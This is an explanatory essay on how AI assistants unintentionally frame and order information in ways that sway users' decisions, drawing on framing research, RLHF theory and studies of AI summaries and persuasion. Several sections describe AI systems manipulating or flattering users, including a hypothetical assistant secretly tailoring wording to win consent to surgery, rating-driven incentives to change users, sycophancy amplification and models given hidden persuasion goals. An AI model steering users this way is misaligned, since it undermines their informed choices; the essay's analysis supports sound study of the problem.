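# AI assistants as unintended choice architects and the ethics of their nudges

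## What is a choice architect, and how can an assistant be one without anyone intending it?

An AI assistant is a conversational system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that informs a user, gives advice or acts on the user's behalf. People ask assistants which laptop to buy, how to answer a landlord and whether to go ahead with an operation. Every reply leaves out some information and presents the rest in a particular order and wording, and decades of psychology research show that such details can change what people choose. An assistant can therefore sway a decision without anyone intending it, whereas familiar cases of objectionable influence involve someone who wants something from someone else.

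Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) defines choice architecture as the way options are presented to a person who is choosing, including their order, wording, grouping and defaults. A choice architect is whoever organises it. In the book's fictional opening example, Carolyn runs the cafeterias of a large city's schools and finds that rearranging the food, without changing the menus, can raise or lower consumption of many items by as much as 25 percent. She cannot avoid influencing what students choose, because the food has to be arranged somehow. Real choice architects include the person who designs a ballot, the parent who describes schools to a child and the doctor who describes treatments to a patient. Thaler and Sunstein remark that most choice architects don't realise they are one.

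A nudge is any aspect of choice architecture that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also take little effort or money to avoid. Placing fruit at eye level is a nudge because people can still choose junk food, which a ban would prevent.

One common nudge is the default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Thaler and Sunstein describe an employee who paid $1,000 into a retirement plan last year and ignores this year's enrolment form. The employer has to decide whether that employee will contribute another $1,000 or nothing. Many people keep the default, partly from inertia and partly because they take it for a recommendation.

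A framing effect is a change in people's choices that comes from describing the same facts differently. Framing effects violate a standard that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1986) call invariance in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*. Two descriptions should lead to the same choice if the chooser would recognise, on reflection, that they describe the same problem. Because this test relies on the chooser's own judgement, we can find a framing effect without knowing which choice is right.

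### The lung cancer experiment

The best-known medical example is from McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some respondents read the outcomes as numbers of people who lived, others as numbers who died. Per 100 patients, the figures were these:

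| | Surgery, survival wording | Surgery, mortality wording | Radiation, survival wording | Radiation, mortality wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| During or just after treatment | 90 live | 10 die | all live | none die |
| After one year | 68 alive | 32 dead | 77 alive | 23 dead |
| After five years | 34 alive | 66 dead | 22 alive | 78 dead |

The choice is hard in either wording because surgery kills one patient in ten almost at once but leaves more alive after five years than radiation does. Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of the 247 people who read the survival wording preferred radiation, against 44% of the 336 who read the mortality wording. Their explanation is that radiation's advantage seems larger when described as a cut in the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero than as a rise in survival from 90% to 100%. Respondents could have avoided the effect by translating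 everything into one form before choosing, but people do not do this spontaneously. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

These treatment choices were hypothetical. The design also compares groups, so it can measure a shift of 26 percentage points but can't identify which respondents were swayed by the wording.

McNeil and colleagues also found that respondents chose surgery more often when they knew which treatment was which, and when they saw life expectancy instead of cumulative probabilities of survival. Neither is a framing effect in the strict sense, because a name adds information and life expectancy is a different statistic from a survival curve. But anyone who explains a treatment, including an assistant, has to decide whether to name it and which statistic to give.

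### Does a nudge have to be deliberate?

Thaler and Sunstein state that some nudges are unintentional. An employer who pays staff every two weeks instead of monthly may be thinking only about payroll. But twice a year the staff get three pay cheques in one month, and the employer may be surprised to find that they save more. In their usage, the pay schedule is a nudge even though the employer was not trying to influence anyone's savings.

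Other writers define a nudge as intentional. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as the "deliberate introduction" of subtle, non-coercive influences to get people to make better choices. The entry credits this concept to Thaler and Sunstein, but their formal definition doesn't require a nudge to be deliberate or to aim at better choices.

Hansen (2016), in *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism*, supports the narrower usage by observing that the noun "a nudge" can refer to any feature of a person's surroundings, while the verb "to nudge" refers to something an agent does. We can speak of nudging by accident, but only in the derivative sense in which we speak of poisoning somebody unintentionally. Hansen and Jespersen (2013) had already proposed keeping the term for intentional attempts, while granting that a setting can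 also influence people accidentally and predictably. Their reason was moral. Responsibility belongs to agents, and a definition that covers both accidents and attempts hides the difference that matters most when somebody has to justify an influence.

Hansen's revised definition of a nudge begins with "any attempt" at predictable influence and requires that the attempt work by using cognitive limits, biases, routines or habits. The attempt need not be benevolent, so a marketing trick qualifies. A person can also nudge without having the concept of a nudge, just as someone can brag without having the concept of bragging.

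Hansen also doesn't count simply providing facts as a nudge, because facts would influence a perfectly rational agent too. This helps with a sentence like "90% of patients survive", which both states a fact and frames it. The number would inform any reader, so the nudge is only the part of its effect that would disappear if the reader converted it into a death rate.

By contrast, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, use a definition that is "outcome-based, not intent-based". They study changes in presentation that influence AI agents instead of people, such as phrases in a product listing that sway a shopping agent. Their definition covers deliberate optimisation, imitation of other sellers and incidental changes. They chose it for a practical reason: they analysed more than six million Etsy listings, and nobody can tell from such data what each seller intended.

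The two camps use the word "nudge" for different purposes, one to measure effects and the other to assign responsibility. For assistants, the wider definition is the better place to start, because the narrower one would exclude most of the interesting cases before they could be examined. Hansen's warning that identifying a nudge doesn't show anyone is to blame for it still applies. But Hansen also calls intentionality a precondition of any normative evaluation, which looks too strong, since people blame careless drivers for collisions they didn't intend.

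### Why an assistant always holds the position

Suppose someone asks an assistant about an operation. The relevant information includes the survival rate, complications, recovery period, price and several alternatives, one of which is to wait. No reply of readable length can cover everything, so the assistant has to select what to include, and it has to put something first. It also has to choose how to word each number. Giving both the survival rate and the death rate does not remove the problem because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes about physicians, one of the two still has to come first. If the assistant refuses to discuss the operation, the user is left with whatever would have happened anyway, which is a default. An assistant that acts for its user literally sets defaults, for instance when it drafts a message to the clinic that goes out unless the user objects.

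None of this requires a purpose. Selection, order and wording come with producing an answer at all. The people who trained the model may never have considered how it should state surgical risk, and it will state the risk in some way regardless. (Whether the fact that some frame is unavoidable excuses the use of any particular one is a separate matter.)

Carolyn's cafeteria is a poor model for an AI assistant. She can walk through the room before the children arrive, and the designer of a web form can look at every field on it, but an assistant composes a new arrangement for each question, so the first person to see it is usually the user it affects. An assistant also often determines which options a user hears about, whereas Carolyn arranges dishes that everyone can see. This makes it harder to apply the definition of a nudge, which requires that no option be removed. A treatment that the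 assistant leaves out is still available at the hospital, so in one sense the assistant has removed nothing, but a patient who has never heard of the treatment cannot choose it.

*Invisible Influence* (Susser, 2019) asks what would follow if the cafeteria rearranged itself for each person who came in, and calls websites and apps that do something similar "adaptive choice architectures". Susser worries mainly about companies that tailor what people see in order to influence them. An assistant adapts more innocently, by responding to what the user has just typed. A frightened question may get a gentler answer than a brisk one, and the two users then decide about the same operation from different descriptions of it. Dialogue makes a frame very easy to escape, because the user can ask how many patients die, but this helps only those who think of asking. Thaler and Sunstein attribute the power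 of frames to people's tendency to accept a question as posed, without checking whether another formulation would change their answer.

Trust can also strengthen an assistant's influence. A user who asks about an operation is asking for something very close to advice, and may take whatever comes first or sounds most reassuring as a recommendation, whereas nobody takes the position of carrot sticks in a cafeteria as advice. Familiarity adds to this influence. On Susser's account, practised users focus on the task rather than the technology, much as someone hammering attends to the nail, so they pay little attention to how the technology presents their options.

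The last difference is how many people one habit reaches. A surgeon who habitually quotes survival rates influences only their own patients, and a colleague may habitually quote deaths, so across a country such habits partly cancel out. If one model serves very many people and has one habit, it influences them all in the same direction. The lung cancer wording changed the choices of 26 people in every 100. If an assistant's phrasing changed only a tenth as many (an illustrative figure), 26,000 of every million users facing such a decision would choose differently, and no single conversation would look odd.

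### The surgery case

Three versions of one example help to separate the ethical questions. In each, a user asks an assistant about an operation their surgeon has proposed. The assistant correctly answers that 90% of patients survive, and the user leans towards accepting. The user would have been less inclined to accept if the assistant had said that 10% die. The versions differ only in the history behind the answer, particularly in what the designer (whoever built, trained or deployed the assistant) knew and wanted.

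In version A, training gave the model a tendency to quote survival rates. Nobody at the company that built it or the company that deployed it foresaw that this would tilt patients' decisions towards surgery.

In version B the designer has measured how the wording tilts users' choices. The designer gave half of a group of users the survival wording and the other half the mortality wording, and more of the first half accepted the operation. The designer read the result and left the assistant as it was, perhaps because a change seemed expensive or no other wording seemed clearly better.

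In version C the designer tuned the wording to produce the tilt. The motive could be kind, if the designer believes the operation is in most patients' interest, or commercial, if the designer is a hospital chain that sells operations.

Versions A and B are both cases of unintended influence, meaning a systematic effect on users' choices that no designer aimed at. They still differ a great deal, because the word "unintended" conflates three questions: whether the designer aimed at the effect, whether the designer foresaw it, and whether the assistant itself can have aims.

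Version B shows that the first two can occur separately, since its designer did not intend the tilt but was aware of it. A rough test of whether a designer aimed for the tilt is to imagine that it vanished overnight. The designer in version C would regard the tuning as a failure and start again, while the designer in version B would have lost nothing that the design was supposed to achieve. The test is harder to apply if B's designer profits from the extra operations. Such a designer may be glad of the tilt without having worked for it, and "left it alone" can then mean anything from indifference to quiet satisfaction.

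Nobody foresaw the tilt in version A, but someone could have. McNeil and colleagues published their result in 1982, and anyone who knew of it could have guessed that habitually quoting survival rates might matter. Version A also becomes version B as soon as someone runs the test, so a designer who would rather plead ignorance has a reason not to run it.

The question of whether the assistant has aims of its own arises in all three versions. In version A, for example, we can imagine two assistants. One quotes survival rates because the medical writing in its training data usually does, and it gives every user the same sentence whatever they then decide. The other has developed a tendency in training, unknown to its designers, to get users to agree to treatment. It uses whichever wording achieves that, such as survival rates for one person and frightening facts about the untreated disease for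 the next. Whether the second assistant really has an aim, or only behaves as if it does, is an open question in the philosophy of mind, but researchers can test for the difference in behaviour between the two. They could find users on whom the survival wording has no effect, or the opposite effect, and see whether the assistant changes its wording for them.

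## Where do an assistant's unplanned framings come from?

An assistant can pick up an unintended slant at several points in its training and use. Its builders first train a model to predict an enormous body of human text (pretraining), then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of its replies. Once people are using the assistant, it also has to condense documents, order options and decide what to ask.

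### Imitating text that already has a slant

Models are pretrained on text that people wrote for their own purposes, so if medical writers usually quote survival rates, the model will too. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that human text also includes manipulative writing, so a model can learn to manipulate without being rewarded for changing anyone's mind. Someone who inspected only the training objective would miss this, because the cause is in the data.

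In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated which stage of training gives models human-like biases. They fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, including the framing effect. Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning still had large effects. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable, T5 scored −0.03 before fine-tuning and 0.50 after it, on a scale from −1 to 1. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates a latent tendency toward bias and that later training changes how it shows.

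This is indirect evidence about assistants' wording. The models were small, and the tests measured how framing affects a model's own choices rather than how the model words options for users. A model might choose a treatment because it is described as having "90% survival" and still report both the survival and mortality rates when asked.

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations between five models and artificial users, starting from questions that people had posted on Reddit. They had one of the five models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, label the persuasive techniques in each reply. Without any instruction to persuade, the models used framing in 34.3% of replies, 29.4 percentage points more than in popular human answers to the same posts.

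Copying people cannot fully explain this, since a model that copied Reddit answers would use framing about as rarely as those answers do. Length may explain part of the difference, because a long reply has more room for any given technique and the count records only whether the technique appears. The models also differed, and GPT-5 stood out for its reliance on framing, so their builders' later choices probably matter too.

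### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which predicts how much raters would like a given reply. They then train the assistant to produce replies with high predicted reward, while penalising it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

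Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this procedure strengthens a habit. Their subject was sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but their first theorem covers any measurable feature of a reply. In the idealised case, the trained model gives reply *y* to prompt *x* with probability

π_trained(*y* | *x*) = π_base(*y* | *x*) · e^(β·*r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*

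Here π_base is the probability before this training, *r* is the predicted reward, β is how strongly the training favours higher reward, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. A feature becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with e^(β·*r*) across the base model's replies.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be in the surgery case. Suppose the model has two possible replies, identical except that one gives the survival rate and the other the death rate. Before training, it uses the survival wording 60% of the time. Raters, who are considering which reply reads better and not anyone's operation, slightly prefer that wording and choose it in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of turning comparisons into rewards, the survival wording gets a reward advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β at 10, training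 multiplies the odds of the survival wording by e², roughly 7.4, so the model now uses it 92% of the time.

By the same mathematics, optimisation only amplifies a bias already present in the reward. It also needs variation in the base model's wording, so it would change little if the model already used one wording almost every time.

The evidence that raters favour agreeable replies is mixed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human preferences. For each, they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference concerned valid claims, where agreeing is the right response.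 On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from real users, but −2.3 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators across five countries.

These results are evidence against the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them. But small margins can still have large effects because of the exponential in the formula above. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also note that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. Agreement also differs from reassuring wording, so their margins don't measure whether raters prefer survival rates to death rates.

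Builders can also have a model rate answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic replies. After 1,000 training steps, a small model trained on criteria that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained on criteria that played them down. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. So a designer who asks for supportive answers may also get some unwanted agreement, though the effect in this experiment was small.

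Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect and required no training, raising inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) suggest that models may affirm people too readily partly because they underestimate how often users want information rather than reassurance. If so, a model could give a comforting answer to a frightened question about surgery because it wrongly assumed the person wanted reassurance.

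### Incentives to change the user

Approval training raises a further possibility, which is that a system learns to change people because changed people give better ratings. Carroll and colleagues analyse this with a causal influence diagram, which separates what a system decides, what its decision affects and what it is trained to maximise. For an assistant the smallest useful diagram is:

**answer → user's state → reward**

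A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if its actions can affect its reward by way of that thing. An assistant's action is its answer, and its reward might be a rating, which the answer can affect through the user's beliefs, mood and preferences. If reassured people give higher ratings than worried ones, the assistant has such an incentive over how reassured people feel. It could raise its ratings by giving better information, but also by presenting the same information more reassuringly.

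In practice, the person responding to the assistant is often a paid rater during training and a patient afterwards. The patient's decision about surgery may have no effect on the reward, but a habit that pleased raters can still carry over into the assistant's conversation with the patient.

A diagram can contain this path even if the system doesn't act on the incentive. Carroll and colleagues list several possible reasons, including too little data or training, limited capacity, and a training process that settles on some other adequate behaviour. For example, if an assistant gave every rater the same sentence about surgical risk, the incentive would exist, but training would have no alternative wording to compare and reinforce. A system can also influence people without any such incentive, as imitation shows.

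The diagram is still useful, because it tells researchers where to look. Carroll and colleagues expect that training incentives will cause a significant share of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice. They also think the time horizon matters. A system rewarded for one reply can exploit only what one reply does to a person, while one rewarded for engagement over many sessions could gain by shifting the person gradually. Researchers could find out whether an assistant acts on its incentive by checking, as in the surgery case, whether its wording adapts to each user. (Some functional definitions of intent in AI systems build on tests of this sort.)

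### What summaries keep and leave out

A summary condenses many texts into one, so its writer, whether a person or an AI, must leave out most of the material. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) studied the AI-written review summaries that TripAdvisor shows for hotels. They collected summaries for 905 hotels in 21 American cities and 96,630 customer reviews, then scored every text for sentiment from −1 to +1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71.

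The difference was largest for hotels with low ratings, up to about 0.45, and was also larger for hotels with few reviews. Quan and Shen suggest that training for helpfulness, safety and engagement gives models a positive tone, and that models default to this tone when the reviews contain little information. The summaries' scores also varied less than the reviews' scores, so the summaries made hotels look more alike than the reviews did.

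The measure is questionable, however. Quan and Shen used VADER, a program that adds up the sentiment of a text's words, and they list its use as a limitation of their study. According to the source code published by NLTK, a Python toolkit for processing language, VADER converts a text's total *x* into *x*/√(*x*² + 15). A text with more positive words therefore scores closer to +1 even if its tone is no warmer. A review with two positive words of strength 2 scores 0.72 and a summary with five such words scores 0.93, a gap nearly as large as the one Quan and Shen found.

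Averaging makes this worse. Imagine a perfectly fair summary, which divides its words between praise and complaint exactly as the reviewers divide. Let each review contain four sentiment words of strength 2, all positive or all negative, and let the summary contain ten. The formula then gives these scores:

| Share of reviewers who are pleased | Average score of reviews | Score of fair summary | Gap |
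| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The second row comes very close to the real averages. As in the real data, the gap is small for excellent hotels and larger for mixed ones. If the summary were shortened to four sentiment words, the gap in the second row would still be 0.14. The hotels are made up and this version of VADER is simplified, so the table shows only that fair summaries could have produced most of the result, not that TripAdvisor's summaries are fair. The larger gap for hotels with few reviews is better evidence of a real slant, because this arithmetic doesn't predict it. A stronger test would be to have people guess a hotel's star rating, some from the summary and others from a sample of reviews.

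Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, found a slant in Amazon's summaries using other measures of sentiment, to which this objection doesn't apply. They traced the slant to how Amazon's software selects reviews. The software first extracts keywords that many reviews of a product mention, then judges sentiment only from reviews that mention those keywords. A small language model turns the results into a paragraph. Genuine buyers write about their own varied experiences, while paid reviewers tend to praise the same general merits at greater length, so paid reviews are more likely to share themes and be selected.

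To test this, Zhai and Ching applied a standard clustering method to archived reviews. It placed 50.35% of probable fakes in a common theme, compared with 41.74% of authentic reviews. They then examined the keywords Amazon displays for 16,921 products on its site. An estimated 74% of reviews fed into the summary for products whose reviews had received a low credibility grade from a review-checking service, compared with 40% for other products. The estimate counts a review once for each keyword it mentions, which probably overstates the difference because fake reviews are longer.

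Nobody can observe directly which reviews are fake, and the products in the two groups may differ in other ways. Zhai and Ching therefore also compared products sold by Amazon itself, which rarely buys reviews, with products from other sellers. The summaries represented more of the reviews for other sellers' products, but only among cheap goods. This fits their explanation, since a seller who buys a fake review usually has to refund the reviewer's purchase, which costs more for expensive products. After Amazon introduced the summaries, the sales ranks of products more likely to have fake reviews rose by around 20% relative to other products, while those of Amazon-sold products fell by around 10%.

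The slant comes from a sensible-looking rule, applied before the language model writes anything, that favours what many people mention. It can therefore arise even if the model doesn't have a cheerful manner. An assistant that used the same rule to summarise patients' accounts of an operation could overrepresent "the staff were kind" and omit a rare complication that each sufferer described differently.

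### The order of options and the choice of questions

Assistants often ask clarifying questions before they answer. In *Controlling the Conversation*, Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) treat each question as dividing the options into groups. The user doesn't yet know the individual options but can sense each group's average value, and picks the group with the highest average. The assistant then divides that group again, and the process repeats until one option is left.

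Suppose a user would enjoy four restaurants to these degrees:

| | Fish | Meat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Formal** | 9 | 1 |
| **Casual** | 6 | 6 |

If the assistant first asks "formal or casual?", the formal options average 5 and the casual ones 6, so the user says casual and ends up with a 6. If it first asks "fish or meat?", the fish options average 7.5 and the meat ones 3.5, so the user says fish, then chooses the formal restaurant and gets the 9. Both questions are reasonable and the user answers honestly, but asking about formality first leads the user away from the best restaurant.

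Order has a similar effect when the assistant proposes one restaurant at a time and asks "this, or something else?" If it starts with the casual fish restaurant, which scores 6, the user compares that with an average of 5.3 for the rest and accepts. If it starts with the formal meat restaurant, which scores 1, the user rejects it. When the assistant then proposes the casual fish restaurant, the other remaining options average 7.5, so the user rejects a restaurant they would have accepted if it had come first.

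Banchio and colleagues prove that this kind of steering can never leave the user with an option worth less than the average of the whole original set. The user therefore won't end up with the formal meat restaurant, but could end up with an option worth 6 instead of one worth 9. Their model is purely theoretical and assumes a platform that pursues its own goal without knowing the user's tastes. They show that such a platform does best by randomising its recommendations, because any fixed order can fail badly with some users.

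A question has the same effect on the outcome with or without that goal. An assistant might ask "formal or casual?" because restaurant guides often sort places that way, and the user would still be led to the same 6. In an essay for Bocconi University, Banchio writes that the same mechanism can guide people well when interests align and lead them elsewhere when interests diverge. The restaurant example suggests that good intentions aren't quite enough, since an assistant that wants the best for its user can still ask the less useful question first. Unlike users in the model, real users can answer "casual, unless there's a formal place with very good fish", but only if they know that such a place might exist.

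### A goal with no instructions about means

Some framings fall between accidental and tuned because a company plans the result but not how the assistant will achieve it. For example, a hospital chain might tell its assistant to encourage patients to accept surgery and leave the wording to the model.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested something similar with Gemini 3 Pro in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for experiments about public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques. Others talked to a model that had the hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to deceive or invent misinformation. An automated judge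 then searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform.

The model told to manipulate used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the model given only a side to argue for. In separate simulated conversations, the rates were 64.5% and 22.3%. In those conversations, a third model, told only to help the person reach a decision, used such techniques in 1.9% of its replies. The simulated rates are higher than those with real people, so they are best compared with each other. That comparison suggests that most unrequested manipulation comes from giving the model a side to argue for.

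The exact percentages are uncertain because the judge, though about 95% accurate on clear examples, agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases. The counts also don't measure influence. In the policy experiments, both models changed beliefs more than written information cards did, with no significant difference between the two models. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief.

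The eight techniques are also much cruder than the framing in the surgery case. "90% of patients survive" contains no threat, guilt or false urgency, so this judge would not flag it, even if an assistant chose those words because they lead people to accept surgery.

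## How far do these framings change what people decide?

In most experiments on AI and persuasion, the researchers choose the slant. These experiments show how a slant can affect people, but an assistant's accidental framings might be weaker, rarer or less consistent. A few studies provide more direct evidence by looking at what people did with a model's ordinary output, slant included. Zhai and Ching's finding about Amazon sales ranks, for example, concerns real purchases, though we can't tell from a sales rank which buyers had read the summary.

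### Summaries that changed the tone of a review

The best-known experiment is by Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. They had language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled every original and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. Their measure of framing change is

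φ = (1/*n*) · Σ 1[*f_c* ≠ *f_s*]

Here *f_c* is the label of an original text, *f_s* is the label of its summary, and *n* is the number of texts. The bracket equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match, so φ is the share of summaries whose label differs from the original's.

In the first version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (July 2025), this share was 21.86%, averaged over four models. The published version gives 26.42%, and UC San Diego's account, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, gives 26.5%. The whole increase comes from two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, which Alessa and colleagues added after a reviewer asked about them. Those two models changed the label of between 26.5% and 27.8% of the product reviews and between 41.9% and 45.9% of the interviews.

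A summary can get a different label from the original text without changing its message. In one of the paper's examples, a tablet's owner likes the apps but complains about the storage, battery and speakers, and is returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, yet the summary seems fair. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabels 8% of texts, and its errors on originals and summaries are independent, about 15% of pairs would differ even if every summary were perfectly faithful. That is roughly the rate for three of the first four models on product reviews. The errors probably aren't independent, because a review that is hard to label tends to have a summary that is also hard to label, so labelling errors should account for fewer differences than this estimate suggests. Even so, the results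 don't show that a quarter of summaries mislead their readers.

Alessa and colleagues tested whether reframing affects decisions by having 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Participants said they would buy the product in 52% of cases after reading the original and in 84% after reading the summary. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more. The paper's abstract describes them as "32% more likely" to buy after reading the summary, but 32 is the difference in percentage points. The relative increase is about 60%, based on the unrounded figures of 52.3% and 83.7% in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*.

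This is a large effect, but it comes from examples that the researchers picked for extreme reframing. In every case, the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. The experiment therefore measures what happens when a summary gets the tone badly wrong, and says nothing about how often that happens. The first version of the paper has the numbers needed to work that out for product reviews:

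| Model | Label changed | Became more positive | Became more negative | Neutral or negative became positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 6.5% | 8.0% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 7.6% | 7.3% | 3.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 10.7% | 23.8% | 3.8% |

Only about 4% of summaries made the kind of change that the buying experiment tested. If each of those raised the chance of a purchase by 31 percentage points and the other summaries had no effect, the average rise would be a little over one point. Shifts in the other direction could cancel that rise, since the most common change was from positive to neutral. Most Amazon reviews are already positive and can't move up, so the rate may be higher for bad products, where a flattering summary matters more. Quan and Shen found the largest gaps for poorly rated hotels on TripAdvisor,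 though they didn't measure bookings.

The result is also less certain than its tiny p-value implies, because a chi-squared test treats answers as independent and each of the 70 people must have judged several products. The reported chi-squared value of 78 would be impossible with 70 single answers. The models were also small or old. The only closed one was GPT-3.5-turbo, and the largest open one was Gemma-3-27B. Newer models didn't do better within this study, but neither Qwen3-4B nor Gemma-3-27B is much like the assistants people use in late 2026.

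### Decisions made with an ordinary assistant

BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes a test closer to everyday use. BIT, a consultancy that began as the British government's "nudge unit", gave 3,793 adults in the UK and the US a series of hypothetical decisions. One group had no AI help, and another had to send at least one message to an assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash before answering. BIT briefed the assistant on each question but did not deliberately bias it.

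In each scenario, BIT varied a detail that shouldn't matter and measured how far it moved people's answers:

| Detail that varied | Shift without AI | Shift with the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much of a hotel room's cost is already lost, when a better room is free | 29 points | 16 points |
| Whether a taxi driver's usually more punctual route happened to cause a missed flight | 32 points | 10 points |
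| A random number mentioned before people guess daily births in the US | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |

The assistant made people more consistent in three scenarios and less consistent in the fourth. In that scenario, participants chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print-and-online subscription for $125. Half of them also saw a decoy, print alone for $125, which offers less than the bundle for the same price. The decoy drew people who had consulted the assistant towards the bundle, but not people without AI.

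BIT's user testing suggests why. Without the decoy, the assistant sometimes warned that the high price was an "anchor", and this warning pushed people towards the cheap option. With the decoy, it correctly pointed out the decoy but still recommended the bundle as the logical choice in a direct comparison. BIT was not trying to sell magazine subscriptions, so this is one of the clearest examples of unintended influence in the experiments. A user who saw only one of the two conversations would have found the advice reasonable.

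The size of these effects is uncertain because many people dropped out. Among those who started, 94% of the group without AI finished, compared with only 70% of the group that had to use the assistant, which was slow. BIT assigned the irrelevant detail at random within each group, so the shift within a group is fairly trustworthy. The comparison between groups is weaker, since people who put up with a slow assistant may have been more careful to begin with. The influence also didn't obviously last, as the groups didn't differ significantly when BIT took the assistant away and posed new problems about decoys and sunk costs.

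An assistant can also change the position people take in their own writing. In an experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), participants wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The share of essays that stayed neutral was 68.9% higher (in relative terms) among people who relied heavily on a language model than among those without one. Heavy users may have cared less about the question in the first place. Someone can also hand in a neutral essay while still believing that money makes people happy.

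A user's own wording can slant an assistant's advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on high-stakes questions that expressed the same probabilities as gains or as losses. The wording changed the category of the recommendation in 32.4% of cases, though it rarely turned a yes into a no. Putting the probabilities into a standard form cut such changes to 6.7% in repeated tests. A patient who asks about the 10% who die may therefore get more cautious advice than one who asks about the 90% who survive, and may take it for an independent opinion. However, the experiment measured only the advice, not its effect on anyone's decisions.

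More information might weaken a frame's effect on people, and an assistant can supply plenty of it. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) includes a small test with students. When students opened at most one card of background information, their decisions differed by 19 points between gain and loss wording, but there was no clear difference when they opened more. However, the students chose how many cards to open, and each topic appeared in only one wording, so differences between students or topics could explain the result. More information did not reliably remove the framing effect in the models, since two of the six kept gaps of 28 to 66 points even when they could read several cards.

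### Slants that researchers planted

When researchers deliberately introduce a slant in an experiment, its origin is less realistic, but they know exactly what the slant is and can compare people who were exposed to it with people who weren't.

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, studied status quo bias, the tendency to stick with whatever is already in place. Their 1,100 participants talked to a scripted chatbot that then offered them a choice. One choice was how to divide a road safety budget between safer cars and safer highways. When the chatbot presented a 60–40 split as the current policy, 51% of people chose it, compared with 14% when it presented an equal split as the current policy. In a choice between two teaching jobs, 70% preferred the more prestigious college if told they already worked there, and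 53% if told they worked at the other one.

These figures compare two opposite slants. When the chatbot named no status quo, 23% chose the 60–40 budget and 55% chose the prestigious college, so slanting the description shifted choices by 28 and 15 points, respectively, from the neutral version. The effect in the job scenario also isn't due to framing alone, because someone who already works at a college on the east coast would have to move across the country to take the other job, which is a real reason to stay.

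Pilli and Nallur report no significant effect in their remaining scenario, a choice between investments, but the counts in their table don't fit that result. In the table, 43 of 58 people chose the moderate-risk company when it was the status quo, but only 12 of 54 did when it wasn't, a difference of 52 percentage points. The reported effect size makes sense only if two entries in the table were swapped or the analysis compared the wrong pair of numbers. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the investment scenario shouldn't count as evidence on either side.

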